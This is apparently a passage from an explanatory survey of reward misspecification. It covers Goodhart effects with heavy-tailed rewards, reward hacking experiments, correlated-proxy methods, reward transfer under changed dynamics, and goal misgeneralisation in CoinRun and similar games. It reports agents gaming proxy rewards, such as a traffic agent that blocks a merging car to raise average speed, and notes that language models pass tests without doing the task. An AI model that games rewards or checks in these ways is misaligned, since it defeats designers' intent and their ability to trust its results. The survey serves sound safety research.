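Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed. In their proof, they move a small probability c/t onto outcomes with a reward above t. The average reward rises by about c or more, while the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/q), where q is the original probability of those outcomes. For example, if c = 10 and t = 1,000,000 with the heavy-tailed distribution from the table, one output in 100,000 earns a reward above a million, the average reward rises by at least 10,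 and the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. Increasing t makes the divergence arbitrarily small. With a light tail, log(1/q) grows at least as fast as t, so increasing t no longer has this effect.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the rewards in use are heavy-tailed by sampling 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat, a language model, and scoring them with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model. The scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous, though one of the statistical tests pointed to a light tail. They also used an optimiser to search for sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results suggest that light tails are typical of such models, although there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many to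 search in full.

Light tails protect the true value only if the error is also independent of it, and Kwa and colleagues think it usually isn't. They give an example where the proxy is right on average at every level of true value. The true value is normal with variance 1. The proxy is exact when the true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and has a normal error with variance 4 when it lies inside. The highest proxy values then come almost entirely from cases inside that range with large errors, so even extreme selection can't raise the average true value much above 1.

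### When can one reward function replace another?

The tail results concern averages over random errors. A designer might want a firmer guarantee that the proxy never rises while the true reward falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call two reward functions *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the return on one reward function while lowering it on the other. Otherwise, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

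"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that unhackability is a very strict requirement. When the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return.

A policy's return is a weighted sum of its occupancies, so each reward function has a single direction in the space of occupancies along which the return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some change in occupancies raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The set of all stochastic policies has room for a small step in any direction, so it contains two policies that differ by such a change.

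When an agent has only a few policies to choose from, there may be no switch that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 1, 2 and 3 and proxy returns of 1, 1 and 5. Switching from A or B to C raises both returns, and switching between A and B leaves the proxy return unchanged. But if the agent can also choose between policies at random, it can use C a quarter of the time and A otherwise, which on average gives a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 1.5. Switching from B to this mixture raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.5.

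So nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, including many that work well in practice. The theorem proves only that a harmful switch exists, not how much harm it would do or whether training would ever make it. An agent that starts with a poor policy may improve on both rewards for a long time before making such a switch.

### What happened in experiments with more optimisation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They built four environments (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game) and nine flawed rewards. Some rewards weighted the right things wrongly, some measured a different quantity from the intended one, and some covered too small an area or period. The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing their network size, their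 training time, the precision of their actions and the accuracy of their observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The proxy was the average speed of all the cars, and the true goal was a short average commute. Agents with small networks merged, but agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, because a merging car slows the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute, since one car never arrived. The behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew, so testing only the smaller ones would have given little warning.

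Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of decline for reward models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to label pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score.

They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The alternative was reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

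best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and vary smoothly with the size of the proxy model. In both curves, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, even though the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, that point has four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

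These curves seem to conflict with the results of Kwa and colleagues, who found light-tailed rewards and proved that light-tailed, independent errors do not cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because a policy that seeks out high errors may produce features that people dislike as well as features that the reward model overrates. They also allow that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the models they tested. The experiments so far don't show which explanation is correct.

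Both sets of experiments used agents that are small by current standards, so the measured peaks do not carry over to current systems. Gao and colleagues themselves warned against extrapolating. They thought their language models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and expected that their curves might break down for models that could. (Current language models do find ways to pass tests without doing the task.)

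### Why a small average error is not enough

A natural response is to train the reward model until its error is low. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) studies what a low error guarantees about *regret*, which is how far an agent's return falls short of the best achievable return.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a learned reward function is correct except in one kind of case, where it gives 1 instead of 0. If that case makes up 1 in 1,000 of the training data, the function's average error on that data is only 0.001. But an agent that can produce the case at will, and can get at most 0.9 in any other way, will produce it all the time. Its true return is then 0 and its regret is 0.9.

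If the data include every combination of state and action, there is a guaranteed limit on regret. Let ε be the learned reward's average error over the data, and let m be the smallest share of the data that any combination receives. The error on any one combination is then at most ε/m. In the worst case, the learned reward is too low by ε/m for the best policy and too high by ε/m for the trained policy, so the average regret per step is at most 2ε/m.

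With 10,000 equally common combinations, m is 0.0001. An average error of 0.001 then gives a limit of 20 on the regret, which is uninformative because the regret cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.000005. Realistic environments have far more than 10,000 combinations, and the data cover them unevenly.

Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that a low enough error guarantees low regret when the data distribution covers every combination. But for any fixed level of error, however low, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. They find that similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy. How the data compare with what the optimised policy will do therefore also matters, and a developer who reports only a reward model's accuracy on held-out data leaves this out.

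Learned simulators have the same weakness. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition. An agent trained inside it learns to repeat that transition. They propose training the simulator against an opponent that looks for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. In their continuous-control experiments, this cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for decisions.

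### Correlated proxies and the worst case

Unhackability is too strict a requirement for a proxy, and average error doesn't account for what the agent will do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) defines reward hacking relative to a *reference policy*, such as the one in use before optimisation. A proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if their correlation is r > 0 across the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true return than the reference policy does.

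This definition fits the idea that optimisation causes the shift, because the correlation may be high on familiar cases and absent elsewhere. It is also lenient, since an agent that wastes nine tenths of its effort exploiting a flaw in the proxy is not reward hacking if it still does slightly better than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a training method, ORPO, that penalises moving away from the reference policy's occupancy.

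ORPO optimises one proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return across that set. The worst case in this *max-min* problem has an exact formula.

To see where the formula comes from, rescale the proxy P and the true reward R so that both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Then R = rP + √(1 − r²)Z, where Z is some quantity that is uncorrelated with P and otherwise unknown. Let p be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² measure how far its occupancy has moved from the reference policy's:

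χ² = Σ μ_ref (μ_π/μ_ref − 1)².

A shift of that size can lower the average of Z by at most √(χ² − p²), since the part of the shift that raised P is already accounted for. The worst true return is therefore

rp − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − p²).

The reference policy scores 0 on this formula, so a positive value guarantees an improvement. The value is positive exactly when p > √(1 − r²) √χ². At r = 0.9, the proxy gain must exceed 44% of the shift √χ², and at r = 0.4 it must exceed 92%. With its penalty set for the same r, ORPO's objective exceeds its value for the reference policy under the same condition, so the two methods agree on which policies are guaranteed to be improvements, but they rank policies differently.

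The guarantee assumes that the new policy does only things the reference policy sometimes did. The correlation places no limit on the true reward of any other behaviour, so the worst case could be arbitrarily bad. The method also needs a fixed proxy, a value for r, and an estimate of the ratio μ_π/μ_ref from a separate neural network.

Liu and colleagues tested it in five environments. In Traffic, the proxy rewards speed and the true reward depends on commuting time. In Pandemic, the proxy leaves out political costs. In Glucose, the proxy is the patient's expected cost and the true reward depends on blood-glucose levels. In Tomato, an agent waters tomatoes in a grid world, and the proxy adds a bonus for reaching a sprinkler. In the language-model task, the proxy comes from a model with 70 million parameters and the true reward from one with 8 billion. The figures below are relative to the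 reference policy, which scores 0. The worst-case figures leave out cases that the reference policy never produced.

| Environment | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
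| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min method optimises the worst case and, as expected, has the better worst case in every row. ORPO has the higher true reward in Traffic, Tomato and the language-model task. That comparison is biased towards ORPO, though, because its setting was the one that gave the highest true reward, which a designer would not normally know. In Pandemic, ORPO raised the proxy reward but had a lower true reward than the reference policy, which meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

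None of the worst-case figures is positive, so no policy in the table is guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. Keeping the reference policy would have scored 0, which means the max-min training did not find the best policy by its own measure. The true rewards did improve under the max-min method in all five environments, which suggests that the worst case is much too pessimistic for these particular proxies.

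Narrowing the set of possible rewards helps. In a second version of the method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The method's worst case within that set was positive: 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. When they used the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore depends on a complete list of relevant features, which the teacher also needed to work out what Fred was looking for.

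Choosing r is also difficult. Liu and colleagues report max-min results for nine values of r in each of four environments, leaving out the language-model task. The true reward beat the reference policy's in only 13 of these 36 results. In Tomato, where the reference policy scores 5.96, the method scored 8.24 with r = 0.4 but 0.13 with r = 0.1 and 0.37 with r = 0.9. A low r ought to keep the agent close to the reference policy, so the fall to 0.13 probably comes from poor estimates or incomplete optimisation. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of cases with known true rewards. That seems the most practical option, but it requires someone to measure the true reward in those cases.

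### When is optimising a proxy safe?

People routinely optimise proxies, often with good results. Schools select on exam marks and engineers select on test scores, and both usually do better than choosing at random. Goodhart's law doesn't imply that optimising a proxy will always fail, and the results above allow several exceptions.

The simplest case in which the link survives optimisation is a proxy whose error is small for every policy the agent could adopt. If the proxy return is always within ε of the true return, then the policy with the highest proxy return has a true return within 2ε of the best possible, however strong the optimisation. This condition is most plausible when the agent has few options and someone has checked them all. A thermostat with a sound sensor can only switch the heating on and off, so it has little scope to change the reading without changing the room's temperature.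 A new action, such as warming the sensor directly, would remove this protection.

Optimisation can still help when some errors are large, as long as the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value. Regressional Goodhart is then the only form that applies, and the designer should expect a true value lower than the proxy score. Capping the reward removes a heavy tail, but it can introduce a new fault. As Kwa and colleagues note, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

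Mild optimisation is often safe even with a poor proxy. In the table of errors, selecting cases with a proxy above 2 worked as well with the heavy-tailed error as with the normal one, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold scores rose before they fell. Picking the best of 10 answers moves a language model only 1.4 units of KL divergence from where it started. But KL divergence is a poor guide to safety when rewards are heavy-tailed, and nobody can tell from the proxy when the gold score has peaked, because the proxy keeps rising afterwards.

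To find the peak, a designer needs a second measure with different errors, such as careful human checks on a sample of outputs. That measure stays informative only while nobody optimises it. If a team trains fifty versions of an agent and keeps the one that does best on the checks, it is also selecting for errors in the checks.

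## Does a reward function carry over to a changed environment?

Strong optimisation can expose some errors in a reward function without any change of environment, but a new environment can expose errors that no amount of optimisation in the old one would have revealed.

An old argument suggests that a reward function should carry over to a changed environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how a system can watch an expert and work out a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. They thought a reward function defines a task better than a policy does, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes them as calling it the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition. Suppose a delivery robot's policy is to turn left at the bakery and then go straight on. If the street by the bakery closes, the policy no longer works,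 but a reward for delivering the parcel still ranks the remaining routes correctly, so the robot can plan a new one.

The true reward function carries over to a changed environment. But a system that learns from behaviour finds only a reward function that fits that behaviour, and many always do. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert's behaviour. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell therefore added rules that favour reward functions under which the expert's action is much better than the next best, and whose rewards are small and mostly zero. These rules are sensible, but they don't guarantee that the chosen function is the true one.

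### Rewards that cancel out

One large family of candidates comes from *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and for each step from s to s′ add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

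where the discount factor γ is the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. Over a path from s₀ to sₙ, each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Everything cancels except γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero where episodes end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Nothing the agent does affects that amount, so every policy's return changes equally and their order stays the same.

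Without discounting, potential-based rewards sum to zero around any closed loop (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Suppose a robot on a bicycle earns a point for each metre it rides towards a flag and loses nothing for riding away. It can ride in circles forever and collect points on half of each lap. With a potential-based reward, it would lose those points on the other half.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the only other change that is safe in general is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Any change beyond these may make a suboptimal policy look best unless we know more about the environment.

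### How a perfect fit fails after one change

An agent starts at S and chooses left or right. Left leads to L and has a true reward of 1, while right leads to R and has a true reward of 0. From L or R, the agent takes one more step, which has a true reward of 0, and the episode ends. Rewards are not discounted. A system watches an expert do this task and learns a reward of 1 for left, 2 for right and −2 for leaving R. Later, the environment changes so that right leads to L.

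| Choice | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Left, before and after the change | 1 | 1 |
| Right, in training (leads to R) | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Right, after the change (leads to L) | 0 | 2 |

The learned reward is the true reward plus a shaping term, with a potential of 2 at R and zero everywhere else. In training, an agent that goes right gains 2 and then loses 2 when it leaves R, so every complete episode gets exactly its true return. After the change, the agent still gains 2 for going right, but it never passes through R and so never loses the 2. It therefore goes right and earns a true return of 0.

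The learner's mistake was to attach the extra 2 to the choice of going right. Had it attached the 2 to *arriving in R*, going right to L would have paid nothing extra and left would still have won. But right always led to R in training, so the data could not separate the two. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. If action a in state s leads to the state T(s, a), the learned reward is

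r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

The training environment's dynamics T are now part of the reward function, and they stay there when the real dynamics change.

### What the training data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much a learner could discover about the true reward from unlimited data. They did this for many kinds of data, five of which are in the table.

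| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Shaping, and moving reward between possible next states so that the average stays the same |
| The exact return of every possible complete episode | Shaping with zero potential at the start, and any change to steps the agent can't reach |
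| Noisy comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and any change to steps the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of episodes | Any change to impossible steps |

Most of this ambiguity is harmless in an unchanged environment, because the remaining candidate reward functions have the same best policy. After a change, their best policies may differ. Even a learner given the exact return of every episode could have learned the faulty reward in the left-right example. Comparing single steps would have revealed the fault, because the step left is truly better than the step right, but the learned reward ranks them the other way round.

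Comparisons are more informative when the rater sometimes makes mistakes. In Skalse and colleagues' model, a rater picks the better of two fragments with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the difference in return and β measures how careful the rater is. With β = 1, the rater picks the better fragment 73% of the time when d is 1 and 88% of the time when d is 2. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how large the difference is, whereas the choices of a rater who never erred would show only which fragment is better. Real raters are unlikely to follow this formula exactly, so the last row of the table is an ideal case.

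Even in that ideal case, the data are consistent with any reward for steps that were impossible in training, such as going right from S to L.

Transfer can also fail when every step in the new environment was already possible in training. Suppose an action leads to L or R with equal probability in training, and the true reward is 0 either way. A learned reward of 500 for reaching L and −500 for reaching R also averages 0, so an expert's behaviour gives no evidence against it. If the probability of reaching L rises to 60%, the average becomes 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500 = 100, and larger learned rewards could make it any number. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. For any average reward you choose, some reward function fits the demonstrations and gives the affected actions that average. Their proof needs rewards that depend on the next state.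 Restricting the reward to the current state and action avoids this problem, but not the earlier left-right failure, where the learned reward already had that form.

The theorem concerns the worst candidate that fits, and few learners would choose rewards of 500 when zeros would fit equally well. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, moving 10 percentage points of probability from one next state to another changes an action's average reward by at most 0.2. So small changes in dynamics should do limited damage at each step, although the damage can build up over a long task. This bound is of little use when an action's destination changes completely.

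Data from a second environment would help more. If the learner saw an expert still going left when both paths led to L, it would have to reject the faulty reward. Skalse and colleagues also recommend using several environments, because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar gaps.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues take a different approach and restrict the reward to the current state. Suppose each action leads to one definite state, and a learned reward r′(s) differs from the true reward r(s) by shaping:

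r′(s) = r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Neither r′(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so Φ(s′) can't either, and all states the agent can reach in one step from s must have the same potential. Fu and colleagues call two such states *linked*, and if a chain of links connects all the states, Φ is constant. The learned reward then equals the true one plus a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy as long as the agent can't change how long an episode lasts. In the left-right example, S leads to both L and R, so a state-only reward couldn't have given them potentials of 0 and 2.

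The guarantee requires that the true reward depend only on the state, that the chain of links cover every state, and that the learned reward reproduce the expert's policy in training. Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that any reward safe under all dynamics must depend only on the state. That seems too strong, since shaping based on the state where the agent arrives is also safe under all dynamics.

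AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. The classifier scores each step by g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g and h are learned. The function h captures the shaping, and AIRL keeps g as the reward.

Fu and colleagues tested whether a reward function carries over in a maze where the agent had to go round a wall on the left in training and on the right afterwards. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the target consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the agent to follow the old path, which was now blocked. In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained from scratch on the state-only reward turned round and crawled forwards on its two working legs. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward and −58.8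 for one that copied the original policy.

These tests support Ng and Russell's claim, but only for reward functions in a suitable form. The restriction can also lower performance. On a running task where the environment stayed the same, the state-only version of AIRL scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8, probably because the true reward there depends partly on the robot's actions.

The left-right example shows the same drawback. The true reward is for going left, whatever lies there, but a state-only learner can only explain the expert's behaviour with a reward for being at L. When both paths lead to L, that reward is the same for either path. This is fine if the designer wanted the agent at L. But if she wanted to keep it off the right-hand path, which crosses a neighbour's garden, the agent may now walk through the garden.

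*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that in some environments, no reward on single steps can express certain tasks. For example, a task might require an agent to turn the same way at two junctions, either left at both or right at both. A reward that makes both of these policies optimal makes either turn optimal at each junction, so turning left at one and right at the other is optimal too.

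### Preferences and things that go with them

All these results assume unlimited data from people who behave exactly as modeled. With ordinary data, learned rewards often depend on features that merely correlate with what people want. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in rewards learned from comparisons. They found that it got worse when the data contained distracting features that had no effect on the true reward, when the stated preferences were noisy, and when the learner could see only part of the state. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the mistake *reward confusion*.

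Suppose people compare clips of a robot fetching fruit and always prefer the riper fruit. The system can detect colour but not ripeness, and in 90% of the pairs the more orange fruit is also the riper one. A reward for orangeness matches the raters' preferences in 90% of new pairs from the same kitchen. The developers may well attribute the other 10% to careless rating, which is one reason noisy preferences make the problem harder to spot. In a kitchen whose fruit turns orange long before it ripens, the reward may be no better than chance at predicting the raters' preferences.

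More comparisons from the first kitchen wouldn't fix this. Comparisons from the second kitchen would show that colour is unreliable, but the system would still need some way to detect ripeness. Optimisation made matters worse, as it does with other flawed proxies. Tien and colleagues found that the policy moved away from the situations in the training data and earned a high reward under the learned function but a low true reward.

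### Reading a written reward as evidence

An agent normally takes a hand-written reward function literally in every environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should instead treat the function as evidence about what the designer wanted, given that the designer wrote it with a particular training environment in mind.

In the best-known example from "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on her training maps, which contain only gold, dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava. The designer never thought about lava, so the reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the function literally drives straight through.

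The inference uses Bayes' rule. Let r̃ be the written reward and r a candidate for the true one. Let V(r̃, r) be the true return, according to r, of the behaviour that r̃ produces *in the training environment*. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(βV(r̃, r)), and so P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r)P(r).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the designer could have written either a reward that sends the robot along dirt or one that sends it over grass. The trip is worth 8 to her on the surface she prefers and 5 on the other. With β = 1, she writes the dirt reward with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵), or 95%, if she prefers dirt, and 5% if she prefers grass. A robot that initially assigns equal probability to the two preferences will, after reading the dirt reward, assign 95% probability to her preferring dirt.

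The robot learns nothing about the value of lava, because the trip across the training map has the same value whether a square of lava is truly worth −10, 0 or 10. All three possibilities stay as likely as they were before. If they are equally likely, lava is worth 0 on average, and a robot that maximises the average will cross one square of it to avoid a detour worth −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan cautiously. If it judges each route by its lowest possible value, it compares −10 with −4 and takes the detour. Their experiments suggest that cautious planning can reduce both side effects and reward hacking.

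In this method, the written reward works much like Kripke's stick S, which fixes the length of a metre without defining it. But unlike the stick, which had one definite length, a written reward usually fits many goals, so the robot has to act without knowing which one is right.

A cautious robot will also avoid a safe new footbridge, and if every route crosses unfamiliar ground, the method gives it little help. The robot must also detect that the ground is unfamiliar. If its sensors classify lava as reddish dirt, it will wrongly treat the lava as familiar ground. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states another assumption, that the designer chose a reward that produces nearly the best behaviour in training. If she copied it from another project without testing it, the reward provides little evidence of what she wants.

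A designer can supply more evidence by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these rewards by the same kind of inference. For a self-driving car, she might write one reward for clear weather and another for snow, without finding a single formula that works for both. The paper reports that this approach reduced designers' work and improved performance. It helps with lava only if someone thinks to include a map that contains lava.

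### Asking a language model what the person meant

People handle unfamiliar objects by using what they know about why someone would want them. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) try to get that knowledge from a language model. In their example, someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot later finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The scrubber is most similar to the paintbrush when images are compared, and the toothbrush is most similar when words are compared, but the person would want the clay for the class.

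GIFT first learns a reward function from demonstrations. A language model, GPT-4o, then compares the demonstrations with default movements in the same scenes and describes the person's likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the model uses that description to match each one to an object from training or label it a distractor. For example, if the model matches clay to a paintbrush, the robot scores a plan involving the clay as if it were a paintbrush, without retraining the reward function.

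Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks for a robot arm: carrying a mug, sweeping up around a spill, packing a backpack and filling a drawer. More than 50 objects appeared across training and testing. They compared GIFT with image similarity, word similarity and the same language model without the inferred intent, mainly measuring how often each method predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7% on the other two. The language model without the inferred intent often missed relevant objects. Image and word similarity made many errors even when the researchers used the test answers to set their thresholds. On a real arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone.

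These results are encouraging, but the "human" preferences in the simulations came from reward functions that the researchers had chosen. The researchers also prompted the language model to describe categories rather than name objects. This works for someone who wants art supplies, but would mislead the robot about someone who wants only paintbrushes. So they partly decided in advance how broadly to read a demonstration, the same question that made it hard to name a kind by pointing at a sample. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred intent can be too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT doesn't yet ask for help or hold back when it is unsure. It guesses about puzzling objects that an inverse-reward-design robot would avoid.

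Amin and colleagues show that if similar states have similar rewards, the error from matching is at most proportional to the dissimilarity between each new state and its match. But their implementation treats any match the model finds as perfectly similar, so the formula gives an error of zero even when the match is wrong. GIFT also doesn't change the learned reward. If that reward contains the old dynamics, as in the left-right example, better matching of objects won't remove them.

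### What an agent must know to adapt

An agent that does well after many kinds of change needs knowledge of its environment as well as a suitable reward. A *causal model* describes which variables affect which others, and so predicts what happens when someone intervenes on one of them. Researchers already knew that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after a shift. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove the converse, that an agent that keeps its regret low across a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, which can be recovered from its policies. If the agent has no regret, the recovered model is exact.

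An agent's choices can reveal its model of the environment. Suppose an agent chooses between a gamble and a safe option. After a certain change to the environment, the gamble is better on average by an unknown amount d. In another situation, it is worse by exactly 1. If the agent faces the second situation with probability q and the first otherwise, and q gradually rises, an optimal agent stops gambling when (1 − q)d = q. If it switches at q = 0.2, an onlooker can infer from its choices alone that d = 0.25.

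Whether an agent must learn how its actions change the environment depends on the range of shifts and on how far ahead it has to plan. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent concerned only with its next reward can be optimal without learning this. With the true reward, such an agent would go left from S without knowing where either path led.

A causal model also doesn't supply the right goal, and an agent may fail to learn that goal even from a correct reward. An agent with the faulty left-right reward would go right as soon as it learned that the path now led to L. If it still believed that the path led to R, it would go left, as the designer wanted.

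## Why can a correct reward still teach the wrong goal?

Even if a reward function ranks every outcome in every environment exactly as its designers would, the agent gets rewards only for the situations that come up in training. It may learn a rule that earns rewards in those situations but leads to outcomes the designers don't want in new ones.

### Wrong goals and lost skills

An agent whose goal has misgeneralised keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. To distinguish this from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path. One is that the agent was pursuing a goal, with occasional random steps, and the other is that it had no goal and only fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. For each explanation, they list the possible goals or sets of reactions and average the probabilities that these assign to the path. The agent's goal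 has misgeneralised if the agent gets little reward in the new environment and the goal explanation makes its path more probable than the other explanation does.

Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed to imitate each kind of failure. When a path led efficiently to the goal's old location, it was typically about eight million times more probable under the goal explanation than under the reaction explanation. When a path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, it was more probable under the reaction explanation. The calculation was feasible because every possible goal was a square on the grid. They concede that in larger environments it is hard to decide which goals to include, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical.

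Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do so. Suppose that the agent that learned to fetch whatever was in the blue bowl has an arm too short to reach the red one. It delivers lemons competently and earns a low reward, so its goal has misgeneralised by Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability, because retraining wouldn't enable the agent to reach the red bowl.

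### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues also gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in reinforcement learning with neural networks. They adapted games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically so that agents can't succeed by memorising a few. They typically trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

| Game | What earned a reward in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
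|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin, always at the right-hand end | Coin at a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner | Cheese at a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
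| Keys and chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles as well as before, so it had kept its skill. It sometimes picked up the coin on its way. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests it was picking up the coin by accident.

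A small change in training largely fixed the problem for the coin agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent reached it far more reliably in the test, and more random levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

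The maze with a line is a less clear case. Every rewarded object in training was both yellow and a line, so the agent failed only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things.

In the game with keys and chests, opening a chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is a good policy when chests outnumber keys, but half the keys are useless when the proportions are reversed. The agent sometimes even tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen.

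### A bad guide and a needless question

Langosco and colleagues deliberately changed their games to produce these failures, while Shah and colleagues found one in an agent that other researchers had trained for a different purpose. In a three-dimensional game, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. For part of many training episodes, a partner that knew the order also visited the spheres, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

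Shah and colleagues then added a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, received repeated penalties and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

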